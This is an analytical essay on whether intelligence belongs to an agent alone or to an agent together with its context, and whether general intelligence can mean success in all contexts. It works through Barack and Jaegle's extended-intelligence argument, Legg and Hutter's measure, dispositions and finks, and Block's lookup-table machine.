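# Whether intelligence requires a context, and whether general intelligence can mean success in all contexts

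## The question and three possible answers

Psychologists and computer scientists usually understand intelligence as a capacity to learn, solve problems and reach goals, and they usually attribute it to an individual, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. But how well an individual does depends on its setting and resources, so researchers disagree about what the word describes. Intelligence may be something in the individual, something an individual can have only in a particular setting, or the individual's success across all possible settings. Researchers also have a related disagreement about "general" intelligence and whether anything could succeed in all settings.

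Sir John Franklin's last voyage illustrates the difficulty. Franklin, a Fellow of the Royal Society and an experienced Arctic traveller, set out in 1845 with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call it the best-equipped expedition in the history of British polar exploration, with a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When the food ran short, the men tried to escape on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy, and perhaps also of lead poisoning from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had by then lived on the island for centuries, and the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island and sought help from the Netsilik, who taught him to make clothes from animal skins, catch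 seals and handle a dog sled. His party survived two winters there and went on to complete the passage.

Boyd and his co-authors tell the story to show that individual cleverness cannot explain how humans manage to live almost everywhere. They write that the sailors had "the same improvisational intelligence as the Inuit", meaning the same flexible ability to work out solutions to new problems. Boyd is blunter in *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, where he writes that the 129 men starved "not because they lacked intelligence" but because they lacked local knowledge and two years was too short a time to acquire it. On this reading, the men's intelligence stayed the same while their performance collapsed. Another reader could conclude from the same deaths that the men's intelligence had always depended on their life aboard ship. The facts of the expedition fit both readings, and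 they do not come from a controlled experiment, since scurvy and lead would impair anyone's hunting.

### Agents, contexts and a score

An agent is whatever acts and whose intelligence is being judged. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) proposes a minimal definition of an agent as a policy, which is a rule that maps situations and rewards to actions, plus the apparatus that carries it out. The context is everything outside the agent that affects how well it does, including surroundings, tools, other agents and culture. The boundary between agent and context can move. When Amundsen landed, Netsilik seal-hunting was part of his context, but it became part of him as an agent once he had learned it.

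A task is a goal in a context, together with a measure of success. Surviving a winter on King William Island and charting its coast are different tasks in the same place.

To be used in mathematics, a context has to be defined more precisely as an environment, which is a rule that gives the agent an observation and a reward after each action. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a game in *Universal Intelligence*. Someone tosses two coins, and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing how many will land heads. The player is the agent, and the guesses are its actions. The environment includes both the coin-tossing and the payout rule, so specifying the environment also specifies the goal.

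V(agent, context) measures how well an agent does a given task in a context. In the coin game, V can be the average number of dollars per round. Suppose one player always guesses one head and another always guesses two, and both play with fair coins and then with loaded coins that each land heads nine times in ten.

| | Fair coins | Loaded coins |
|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one head | 0.50 | 0.18 |
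| Always guesses two heads | 0.25 | 0.81 |

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time. With the loaded pair, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds (0.9 × 0.9). Which player is better depends on the coins, and we can't say more than that until someone defines "better".

### Three ways to get from the score to intelligence

One way is to leave the table alone and look at the players. On a no-context definition, intelligence is a function of the agent only:

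intelligence(agent) = f(features of the agent)

The features might be memory, the way the agent reasons, or the process by which it reaches an answer. On this view, success in a particular context may be evidence of these features, but it isn't part of intelligence itself. The two coin-players might then be equally unintelligent, since each follows a fixed rule and ignores the coins. In *Adaptive Intelligence*, the psychologist Sternberg (2021) describes the habit of thought behind such definitions in psychology. Some of his colleagues treat intelligence as a single general factor behind test scores, and others as working memory, something in the brain, or several separate "intelligences", but nearly all of them place it inside the person.

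Sternberg thinks they are wrong, and his alternative is a form of the context-bound view, on which intelligence is a function of the pair:

intelligence(agent, context) = V(agent, context)

Barack and Jaegle imagine an agent A that can do many things in context X and almost nothing in context Y. They call A-in-X intelligent and A-in-Y not, and they treat the everyday sentence "A is intelligent" as shorthand for "A-in-X is intelligent." Sternberg separates the task from the situation, so he speaks of an interaction between person, task and situation, but he agrees with Barack and Jaegle that intelligence does not depend on the person alone.

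Weaker claims can sound like this view. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it a fallacy to think that intelligence happens only in the brain. One can agree with her and still hold that intelligence belongs to the agent, if the agent has a body as well as a brain.

The remaining way is to keep every entry in the table and add them up. On an all-context definition,

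intelligence(agent) = the sum, over every possible context, of w(context) × V(agent, context)

where w is the weighting, the rule that fixes how much each context counts. The result is a single number for each agent, as on a no-context definition, but the number is a summary of what the agent achieves and says nothing of how it does so. It also depends on w. If the two kinds of coin count equally, the player who always guesses two heads wins, with an average of 0.53 against 0.34. Once fair coins carry more than about 72 per cent of the weight, the player who always guesses one head wins instead. The table itself gives no reason to prefer either weighting.

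Legg and Hutter point out that a measure of intelligence cannot count all contexts equally, because there are infinitely many environments. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had weight zero, every agent would score zero. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments that a shorter computer program can describe. One of the main disputes over their definition is whether this choice is principled or arbitrary.

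### Varying performance and varying intelligence

Nobody denies that V(agent, context) changes with the context. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give examples in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A server running a language model is useless in a desert without a power source, and a human achieves very little at the bottom of the sea or in the centre of a star. Someone who defines intelligence without a context can accept these examples. The disputed claim is that intelligence itself, and not just its results, belongs to the agent and context together.

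That claim does not follow from the examples alone. People commonly credit one another with abilities they have no chance to use, as when they say that a pianist can play even though there is no piano in the room. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, observes that philosophers call an ability "general" for two reasons and sometimes confuse them. They may mean that someone can have the ability without an opportunity to use it, or that it covers a wide range of circumstances. The pianist's ability is general in the first sense but may still be limited to the piano. The term "general intelligence" invites the same confusion. Franklin's men could have kept their intelligence on the ice, as Boyd says, even if it was not the kind that works everywhere.

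Barack and Jaegle base their case on more than varying performance. They describe their thesis as a metaphysical claim about which thing in the world is intelligent, and say explicitly that it is not a claim about how to test for intelligence. The thesis therefore needs an argument that the context is part of what is intelligent, rather than just a condition for showing intelligence.

### Some contexts, most contexts, all contexts

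Almost anything succeeds in some contexts. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so a program that does nothing succeeds there as well as any other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, however, hold that no finite being could achieve every possible goal in every possible environment. If they are right, nothing could have "general intelligence" in the sense of success in all contexts. An all-context definition does not require success in every context, because it sums an agent's weighted success across them. An agent can have a high total while failing in any number of contexts that carry little weight.

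Among ten contexts, "most" means at least six. If there are infinitely many contexts, we can't count them this way, so a claim about most of them has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to weight them.

Comparing two agents requires no weighting of contexts if one does at least as well as the other in every context and better in at least one. That agent is then at least as intelligent on any all-context definition. In the coin game, a player who counts heads and settles on whichever guess has been right most often earns, in the long run, about 0.50 with fair coins and 0.81 with loaded ones, matching or beating both fixed guessers. But this advantage lasts only while the list of contexts is short. In a game with loaded coins that pays only for the guess "one", however they land, the player who counts heads would keep guessing two and earn nothing.

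### Doing and learning to do

The player who counts heads raises another ambiguity, whether intelligence means what an agent can do now or how well it can learn. At the first toss this player knows no more than the others, but it will improve. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do more. Most standard intelligence tests are what they call static tests, which record what someone can solve today. A dynamic test gives feedback after each problem and records how the person adapts, which is fairer to someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling.

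The choice between doing and learning is partly a choice of time scale. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter look for intelligence in the ability to learn as fast as the problem allows, because an agent that solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience, and one that solves it eventually may only have tried a vast number of possibilities.

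Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide in the same way. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the system must be able to do tasks from the start or must be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. The paper favours learning, partly because one can measure how fast a system learns a new task, whereas a test of everything a system can do would never be finished.

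Judging an agent by how well it learns, instead of by what it can do, still involves a context. Franklin's men had two years on the ice and failed to learn what they needed, while Amundsen learned it from people who already knew. How fast an agent learns depends on where it is and who can teach it.

### From tested contexts to untested ones

All three answers leave open whether an agent's success in every context tried so far is a reason to expect success in a new one. Psychologists and AI researchers call it transfer when an agent uses a skill learned in one context to succeed in another.

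Success in one context does not logically guarantee success in another, as the coin game shows. After a long run with loaded coins, the player who always guesses two and the player who counts heads make identical guesses and earn identical sums, so an observer could not tell them apart by their winnings. With fair coins, the first player drops to 0.25, while the second gradually rises to about 0.50. Barack and Jaegle similarly say that researchers can connect intelligence test results with performance elsewhere "empirically – but never necessarily". The empirical connection may still be strong. If nearly all players count heads, a good record with one pair of coins is good evidence of how a player will do with the next pair.

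Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the dispute. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought a definition of this sort should be judged by how satisfactory it is compared with its rivals, and that it made little sense to ask whether it was right or wrong. A satisfactory definition is close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. Philosophical arguments and thought experiments can help with choosing a definition, but not with predicting how a given agent will perform. Mathematical definitions and theorems can establish what no agent could do, but only under their assumptions about contexts and weights. Studies of people and tests of AI systems measure how far success carries over between the contexts researchers have tried. They don't settle what happens in other contexts, or whether intelligence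 belongs to the agent alone or to the agent and context together.

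## The argument that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context

Barack and Jaegle's thesis of "extended intelligence" holds that only an agent-in-context can be intelligent. They argue roughly as follows. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks. A disposition belongs to whatever system would produce the result when something triggers it. An agent without its context would not produce the result. So the disposition, and therefore the intelligence, belongs to the agent and the context together. The argument is weakest on how to decide what is part of the system and what is part of the trigger.

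### Intelligence as a disposition

A disposition is a property that shows only under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Barack and Jaegle think intelligence is a disposition too, since calling a student good at maths implies that she could solve problems she has never seen. They also set a minimum, so a rock, which can't play tennis at all, doesn't count as playing it extremely badly. Any performance above the minimum, from dismal to perfect, counts as some degree of intelligence.

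They assume more than they prove that intelligence depends only on what an agent would achieve, though they give reasons for preferring this premise to two alternatives. If intelligence were a mechanism, a particular organisation of parts and activities, then people with differently organised brains would have different intelligences even if they could do all the same things. If it were a capacity with a high standard of success, it would exclude poor performers, as a capacity to make tasty pancakes excludes a cook who makes bad ones. Anyone who thinks intelligence depends on how an agent reaches its answers will disagree with the premise.

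### Which system lights the bulb

Barack and Jaegle use a circuit made of a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket to work out which system has a disposition. If someone screws in a bulb, it lights. The battery by itself only drives current through any attached wires, the wire only conducts, and the socket only passes current on. No single part or pair of parts would light a bulb, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit.

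Barack and Jaegle do not list the bulb as part of the system. Nothing lights without it, but they treat its arrival as the trigger, while they count the wire as a part. They could instead have said that the battery is disposed to light a bulb if someone connects it to a wire, a socket and a bulb. They come close to this when they credit the battery with a disposition to produce current through attached wires, because they are describing a disposition of one part by naming things around it. The choice of what to count as part of the system matters little for a circuit, but for a person it decides whether the surroundings are part of what is intelligent.

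### Finks and autofinks

If the circuit has its disposition, it seems that a bulb would light if someone screwed it in. Barack and Jaegle start from a similar conditional definition, which the philosopher David Lewis discusses in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997): a thing is disposed to give response R to stimulus C if, and only if, it would respond with R if it underwent C.

The philosopher C. B. Martin had already found counterexamples in both directions. Suppose a wire can conduct electricity, but a device short-circuits it the instant it is connected to a battery. The wire has the disposition, yet it would not conduct if connected. Martin called such a device a fink. A device that works in reverse could make a non-conducting wire conduct at the moment of connection, so that the conditional is true although the wire lacks the disposition.

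Barack and Jaegle therefore give up the definition and keep only half of it, the claim that if a system has a disposition, then a conditional of this kind is true of it. Carnap, Ryle, Goodman and Quine held something similar, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there are good reasons to doubt it, including the fink. Barack and Jaegle answer that one must judge the conditional by how things actually are. Kitchen glass doesn't harden when a hammer hits it, and ordinary wires don't go dead when someone connects them. They reject objections that depend on imagining a different kind of glass or wire. *Unfinkable dispositions* offers a less drastic repair, which requires the conditional to hold only in ideal conditions, where nothing outside the object interferes.

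Barack and Jaegle hold that a system with a disposition needs only some trigger to which it would respond. They concede that the same trigger need not work in every possible situation.

They then define an autofink as a system that prevents its own disposition from showing, and argue that no such system can exist. If a system had a disposition but also contained a part that always blocked the response, it would not respond when triggered. But having the disposition implies that it would respond, so either the system never had the disposition or someone has drawn its boundary in the wrong place. They can therefore test a candidate system by imagining the trigger and asking whether the system would respond. A battery on its own fails this test, because it lights nothing when someone screws a bulb into a socket across the room.

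Philosophers disagree about the impossibility claim, as the discussion note *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* explains. Sungho Choi thinks nothing can be its own fink. Randolph Clarke thinks some things can, and his example is a person with a strong person's muscles whose own make-up prevents them from lifting. If such a person is still strong, failing the test does not prove that a system lacks the disposition. Barack and Jaegle could perhaps accept this, since they already say the verdict in each case depends on the best explanation of the failure.

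### Otto, Notto and Wotto

They apply the test to three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting an example by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto wants to walk from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum. He makes wrong turns and backtracks, but the streets form a regular grid, and random turns within it will eventually get him there. Notto carries a notebook of directions and arrives more reliably. Wotto has gone hiking in the woods, lost his phone, and wants to get back to his car. He can only wander, because the woods have no grid and his illness prevents him from using the cues other hikers would.

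Otto and Notto pass the test, since each would navigate if he were in Manhattan, but Wotto fails it. Either he has no disposition to navigate, or the disposition belongs to a system that includes more than Wotto. Barack and Jaegle generalise from this that "every agent alone is an autofink", because agents usually can't perform tasks unless parts of their context are present. On their final account, even Otto without his notebook is really Otto-in-Manhattan, since he could not navigate without the grid.

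### Carbon dioxide and oxygen

Barack and Jaegle themselves raise an objection they call "profound". A plant has the disposition to produce oxygen and can't do so without carbon dioxide, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. So a thing can need something outside itself without forming a larger system with it, and the same may be true of Otto and his street grid. The autofink test can't rule this out because, repeated often enough, it identifies everything necessary for the performance, whether or not it is part of the system.

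They reply by adding a specificity condition. A part of the surroundings belongs to the intelligent system only if the system needs it for the task in question and it is not present across different types of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but he also needs it to play tennis or solve maths problems, so oxygen is an outside support. The notebook and the grid help with navigation in particular, so they are part of the system that navigates.

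The condition excludes oxygen from the system, but it may not exclude the carbon dioxide in the plant example. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but it can draw up water and bend towards the light without it for at least a while. If these count as different tasks, carbon dioxide is specific to producing oxygen, so the condition makes it part of the system. Barack and Jaegle do not return to the example.

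The specificity condition also creates a problem for things that are useful for nearly everything. Barack and Jaegle count language and culture among the contexts that make humans intelligent. But language helps people navigate, trade, raise children and sit exams, so by this condition it looks more like oxygen than like a notebook. If Notto began to use his notebook for his shopping, his medicines and his friends' names, it too would drop out of the intelligent system, because it had become more useful to him.

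The agent is also present across all its tasks, so the condition would exclude it too, but Barack and Jaegle make an exception, writing that "for better or worse, we presuppose the agent". They also say that their two conditions together are neither necessary nor sufficient, and claim only to have captured a range of central cases. This is a modest basis for concluding that no agent is ever intelligent by itself.

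### Putting the context into the trigger

Barack and Jaegle say that Otto passes the autofink test because "if Otto were to be placed in Manhattan, Otto would navigate". Here Manhattan is part of the trigger, and the system is Otto alone. They later say that Otto without Manhattan is an autofink, which moves the city from the trigger into the system. All three cases can be described either way.

| | Context in the system | Context in the trigger |
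|---|---|---|
| Otto | Otto-in-Manhattan is disposed to reach the museum slowly. | Otto is disposed to reach it slowly if he is on the grid. |
| Notto | Notto-with-notebook-in-Manhattan is disposed to reach it reliably. | Notto is disposed to reach it reliably if he is on the grid and has his notebook. |
| Wotto | Wotto-in-the-woods is not disposed to reach his car. | Wotto is disposed to reach his car if he has his phone, and he has lost it. |

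The two columns predict the same behaviour, so no observation of the three men could favour one over the other. The right-hand column also meets Barack and Jaegle's own requirement that a system with a disposition have some trigger, since being on a street grid is a trigger for Otto. By that standard, an agent that would succeed at a task somewhere is not an autofink, so the general claim about agents fails.

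One of their own examples supports the same conclusion. To show that a fink need not do anything, they describe someone who is disposed to stay awake after a cup of coffee but doesn't stay awake where oxygen is short. This person keeps the disposition, and the lack of oxygen only stops it from showing. It seems they could describe Wotto in the same way, with the lost phone in place of the lack of oxygen.

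They consider the suggestion that the intelligent thing is sometimes just the agent, and call its spirit "agreeable", but answer that the surroundings contribute too much to leave out. Otto can navigate only because of the grid, and beavers depend on dams. Animals and people inherit such structures from earlier generations and build their own skills around them. This is a good reason to mention the surroundings when explaining a performance, but the plant example showed that a thing can need something without including it.

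Lewis's paper suggests another description. He writes that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and they produce the response jointly. Otto is disposed to make progress on a regular grid, and the grid is disposed to bring persistent walkers to their destinations. The journey needs both dispositions, but one belongs to Otto and the other to the grid. Similarly, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, compared many definitions and found that they commonly treat intelligence as a property an individual agent has "as it interacts with its environment". Such definitions mention the environment but still attribute intelligence to the agent.

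In a footnote, Barack and Jaegle say that they would not mind if someone used the word "agent" for what they call the agent-in-context. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about where to draw the boundary of the agent. But the disagreement is not entirely verbal, because they insist that they are making a claim about the world.

### Keys, cities and weight

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Barack and Jaegle, but philosophers had already debated a similar question about keys. A property is intrinsic if any perfect duplicate of the thing would share it, and extrinsic if a duplicate in different surroundings might lack it. Mass is intrinsic, whereas being a brother is extrinsic because it depends on someone else. Most philosophers took dispositions to be intrinsic, but in 2003 Jennifer McKitrick argued that some are extrinsic.

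In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) sets out McKitrick's examples and tries to refute them. A key that opens a door can no longer open it if someone changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. A city that is vulnerable to air attack stops being vulnerable if its government builds a perfect defence system outside it. A person's weight on the Moon is about a sixth of their weight on Earth.

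If McKitrick is right, Barack and Jaegle's conclusion does not follow, even if Otto loses his ability to navigate when he leaves Manhattan. The key's power to open the door depends on the lock but still belongs to the key. Similarly, a person weighs less on the Moon, but that weight belongs to the person rather than to the person and the Moon together. Intelligence could likewise depend on the context and still belong to the agent. Barack and Jaegle use McKitrick's signs for recognising a disposition, but they explicitly take no position on how their boundary between agent and surroundings relates to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties.

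Park disagrees with McKitrick and thinks the key never loses its disposition to open the door. It would still open the door if someone put the old lock back, and the city is still vulnerable because bombs would destroy it if the defences failed. Park treats the lock and the defences as part of the condition under which the disposition manifests, and thinks the disposition itself depends on the structure of the key or the city. On this view, Otto still has his disposition when he is in the woods. McKitrick and Park disagree about whether surroundings can remove a disposition, but both attribute it to the object, so neither view supports extended intelligence.

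Park's solution, however, makes dispositions too easy to have. If a key is disposed to open a door because it would open it after someone changed the lock, then every key is disposed to open every door, since a locksmith could always fit a matching lock. Intelligence would be just as easy to have. Even a program that does nothing would be disposed to succeed, since some environments reward any behavior. Putting the context into the trigger lets us attribute intelligence to the agent, but we still have to say which triggers count.

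*Capabilities* (2024), a paper on how to classify abilities, proposes testing where an ability belongs by asking whether gaining or losing it requires a physical change in its bearer. Learning a programming language physically changes a student's brain, but a person can gain the authority to give orders without changing physically. By this test, Notto's ability to follow written directions belongs to him, but his ability to reach the museum this afternoon depends partly on whether the notebook is in his pocket. Amundsen's lessons from the Netsilik changed him, whereas hiring a hunter would have fed his party just as well without making him any better at catching seals.

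*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu 2026) gives an example that shows why the difference matters. Two systems have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive reports on all fifteen possible connections in a different network of the same six places. One makes a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. Their equipment, record and new information are the same, so the difference in what they do must come from the systems themselves. Similarly, a second Notto might follow his notebook as well as the first but be unable to write a new one in Boston.

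Wu recommends that any claim about a capacity name its bearer, the time, the family of tasks, the permitted inputs and the available resources. This prevents people from changing the bearer halfway through an argument, but it does not settle which bearer is the true thinker. Barack and Jaegle are right if they mean that "Otto is intelligent" tells us little without such details. But the argument from autofinks is not enough to support their further claim that the sentence has the wrong subject.

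### When a context becomes a new one

Another objection to extended intelligence is that it makes intelligence too specific to be a useful concept. If every change of context produces a new agent-in-context, Otto with his notebook in the morning is a different bearer of intelligence from Otto with his notebook in the evening, and one can't compare them.

Barack and Jaegle answer that some features of a context can vary without making a new agent-in-context, while others can't. They compare this to fitting a line, y = mx + b. Changing the slope m or the intercept b, which are parameters, gives a different line, but the variable x can take many values while the line stays the same. In a context, the hour of the day might be a variable and the presence of the notebook a parameter.

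This shows that the thesis does not require treating every context as new. But Barack and Jaegle decline to say which features are variables, and accept that their view is compatible with treating all of them as parameters, so this only partly answers the charge. The choice can matter a good deal. The coin-player who always guesses two heads earns 0.25 per round with fair coins and 0.81 with loaded ones. These scores belong to two different agents-in-context if the loading is a parameter, but to the same one if it is a variable. In the second case, summarizing the agent-in-context's overall performance in a single number requires a weighting, just as an all-context definition does. If nearly everything outside the agent were a variable, the agent-in-context would hardly differ from the agent.

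### Fred and George

Barack and Jaegle conclude from their thesis that intelligence is context-bound, exists only relative to particular tasks, and cannot be compared across agents in different contexts.

For the first, they invent two characters. Fred is a master toolmaker of the Mousterian, a Stone Age culture, who has spent years learning to strike sharp, reliable axes from stone. George lives in an automated city in the clouds in the year 3000. He pushes buttons in a factory that makes excellent tool parts even when he isn't paying attention. Fred seems more impressive, but George's output is far better. George would also do better on a modern aptitude test, because he has practiced half-heartedly for six months and Fred has never seen such a test. Fred would do better on a test built around his own world.

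Raising both men from infancy in George's world might make the comparison fair. Barack and Jaegle reply that nobody can assume Fred would do well there. He got his apprenticeship partly because of his family, and kept it by submitting to authority for many gruelling years. His patience with failure might help him in the year 3000, but his submissiveness might not. They are right that Fred's record gives little guidance here, but the question of who would do better could have an answer even if nobody knows it. The experiment would compare two people in one context, which Barack and Jaegle otherwise allow.

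Other agents are also part of the context, and they can directly affect an agent's success. *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* uses a simulation based on a minority game, in which the players who pick the less popular option win. A rule for picking the winning side stops working if everybody adopts it, because everybody is then in the majority. The paper concludes that an agent's intelligence, and not only its success rate, depends on the other agents. The game shows that success depends on them, but the conclusion about intelligence follows only if intelligence and success are the same thing, which the paper goes on to claim.

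The second consequence is that there is no intelligence apart from some set of tasks. A maths exam with a calculator requires different skills from the same exam without one, so changing the context changes the task. It is also hard to tell whether two tasks are different, because theorists can describe the same activity in several ways, and different activities can have the same mathematical description. Agents with limited memory and processing power also tend to specialise, making different compromises in different places.

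### Comparing intelligences

The third consequence, incommensurability, is the most ambitious, and Barack and Jaegle defend a stronger and a weaker version of it. Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. They tie if the tests are weighted equally, and any other weighting puts one of them ahead, as with the coin-players. Barack and Jaegle take a similar pair from Crosby and Shevlin, a Resilient Expert that does fairly well under many conditions and a Fragile Genius that does brilliantly under very few. The question of which is more intelligent has no answer until someone says how much each condition counts.

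This weaker version is correct, and it allows plenty of comparison. Barack and Jaegle accept that one agent-in-context can outperform another at a named task, or across a set of tasks under a stated weighting. They also accept that Otto is more intelligent with his notebook than without it, as measured by successful journeys.

The stronger version is that it is meaningless to say one person has more general intelligence than another. On this view, g, the general factor that psychologists extract from test scores, measures only a specific disposition to do well on tests in classroom-like settings. Whether that disposition also shows up in other settings is a factual question, and a claim about whether it belongs to the agent alone or to the agent together with its context can't settle it.

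### The claim that strictly general AI is impossible

Barack and Jaegle conclude from the same reasoning that AGI in the strict sense is impossible, and that the idea is incoherent unless someone qualifies "general". One objection is that engineers might build a system that outdoes the smartest human at every task humans now perform, which would seem to refute this conclusion.

They reply that such a system would need technologies and institutions that do not exist in the present context, C. It would arrive in a changed context, C', where people would have the system to use, much as George has his factory. It is therefore fair to compare the system with humans in C', but not with humans in C.

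This is a reasonable point about fair comparison, since a person who is allowed to hand every task to the machine can't do much worse than the machine. But the point does not show that the machine is impossible or lacks any ability the objector assumed it had. One can also compare the machine with a person who works without it, as long as one states that this is the comparison.

The claim that general intelligence is impossible seems to mix two ideas. If only agents-in-context are intelligent, then nothing is intelligent apart from all contexts, and "general intelligence" in that sense is incoherent. But "general" can also mean that an agent A would do well in each context, taken one at a time. Barack and Jaegle's vocabulary can express this: for every context X, A-in-X performs its tasks. This may be false, and even provably false, but the proof would have to come from facts about contexts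 and agents, not from the decision to call A-in-X, instead of A, intelligent.

The more recent paper *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a set of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a standard of performance and a budget of resources. A claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete if it omits the distribution, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete until someone adds whom she is taller than. Anna is still the one who is taller, however, and the paper similarly doesn't need to attribute intelligence to a composite of agent and context. It still reaches much the same practical conclusion as Barack and Jaegle, that general intelligence is always relative to something.

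### Survival as the required context

Some writers hold that one particular context is essential to intelligence. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, defines intelligence biologically as the ability to survive. An organism depends on its environment and has to keep producing and repairing itself, and this precarious dependence is why anything matters to it. Instincts and reflexes that serve the organism are as intelligent as reasoning. A computer program has nothing of its own at stake, so on this view any intelligence it shows is that of the people who made it or use it.

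Bruiger's account goes well beyond extended intelligence, which allows a program in a suitable context to be part of something intelligent whether or not the program is trying to stay alive. The account explains where living things get their goals, but it has more trouble explaining performance. A chess program can beat the person who wrote it, so its skill can't simply be the programmer's. Bruiger also accepts that the definition makes every living thing intelligent, since whatever is alive has survived so far, but this is broader than the ordinary use of the word.

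In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) also ties intelligence to situations, describing it as an evaluation of how a system behaves in them. But Klotz keeps survival separate from intelligence and asks whether general intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence, while humans have already created threats to their own existence. Such comparisons make it awkward to define intelligence as the ability to survive, because a long-lasting lineage would then count as highly intelligent however little it could learn. They can't show that intelligence shortens the life of a species, since humans are a single case with a short record.

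## Definitions that leave context out, and the lookup-table thought experiment

Someone who rejects Barack and Jaegle's premise, and thinks that intelligence depends on what goes on inside an agent, may be able to define it without a context. Such a definition has to name a feature of the agent without mentioning a context, which rules out "quick at learning chess". The feature can change as the agent learns or suffers an injury, but it must not change merely because the agent moves to another context.

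Many researchers hope to find such a feature. *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) describes the field of artificial general intelligence as a search for "principles of intelligence that operate independently of a specific problem domain". One candidate is a kind of internal processing, such as reasoning from general principles instead of looking answers up. Another is efficiency, meaning how well an agent performs with little data, little memory or a short program. Psychologists have more often proposed a general capacity that underlies performance on many different tasks.

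Legg and Hutter collect several definitions that leave context out. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and Woodrow as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter object that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. They prefer to treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever these are, because a machine might succeed through capacities that no human has. They also ask whether a 1921 definition that includes "knowledge possessed" would make a library intelligent.

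### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. He uses it to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every situation they meet or might have met, yet only one of them be intelligent. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

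Block argues against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thinks judges are too easy to fool for their verdict to define intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and offers his opponents a better definition, that intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to any series of remarks. He says "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, can have this capacity without ever giving a sensible reply.

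Then he describes a machine that meets this definition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation, B. The interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on until the hour is over. Another version stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the interrogator might say at each point, which avoids much repetition.

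The machine has a sensible reply to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. Block says a machine that people build with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children brought up skilfully by their parents do.

Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves on the other board. Once we know this, his games are no evidence that he is clever. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent without any copying. If the same table had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

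Block thinks the argument extends beyond conversation to every kind of context. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like movie cameras and send the brain grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of these grids can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list these too, and build a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every possible situation, for as long as the table covers. Block accepts this time limit because people also live for a limited time.

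If Block is right, success in all contexts is not sufficient for intelligence, because how an agent succeeds also matters. This is a problem for all-context definitions such as Legg and Hutter's, under which a person and a lookup table that respond identically are the same agent and get the same score. Legg and Hutter could answer that they measure how much an agent can achieve, while Block asks whether it thinks at all. That distinction is fair, but it fits poorly with their aim of capturing machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense".

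The argument gives only limited support to no-context definitions. Block rules out one way of producing replies but doesn't say which other ways are good enough. He writes that the machine lacks "richness" of processing, and wishes he could say more about what that is. He also doubts that all intelligence involves a single kind of processing. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their movies and read their contributions to our journals, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent on learning that their minds worked differently from ours. A definition could require success in many contexts and also exclude mere lookup, and Block's machine would not be a counterexample to it.

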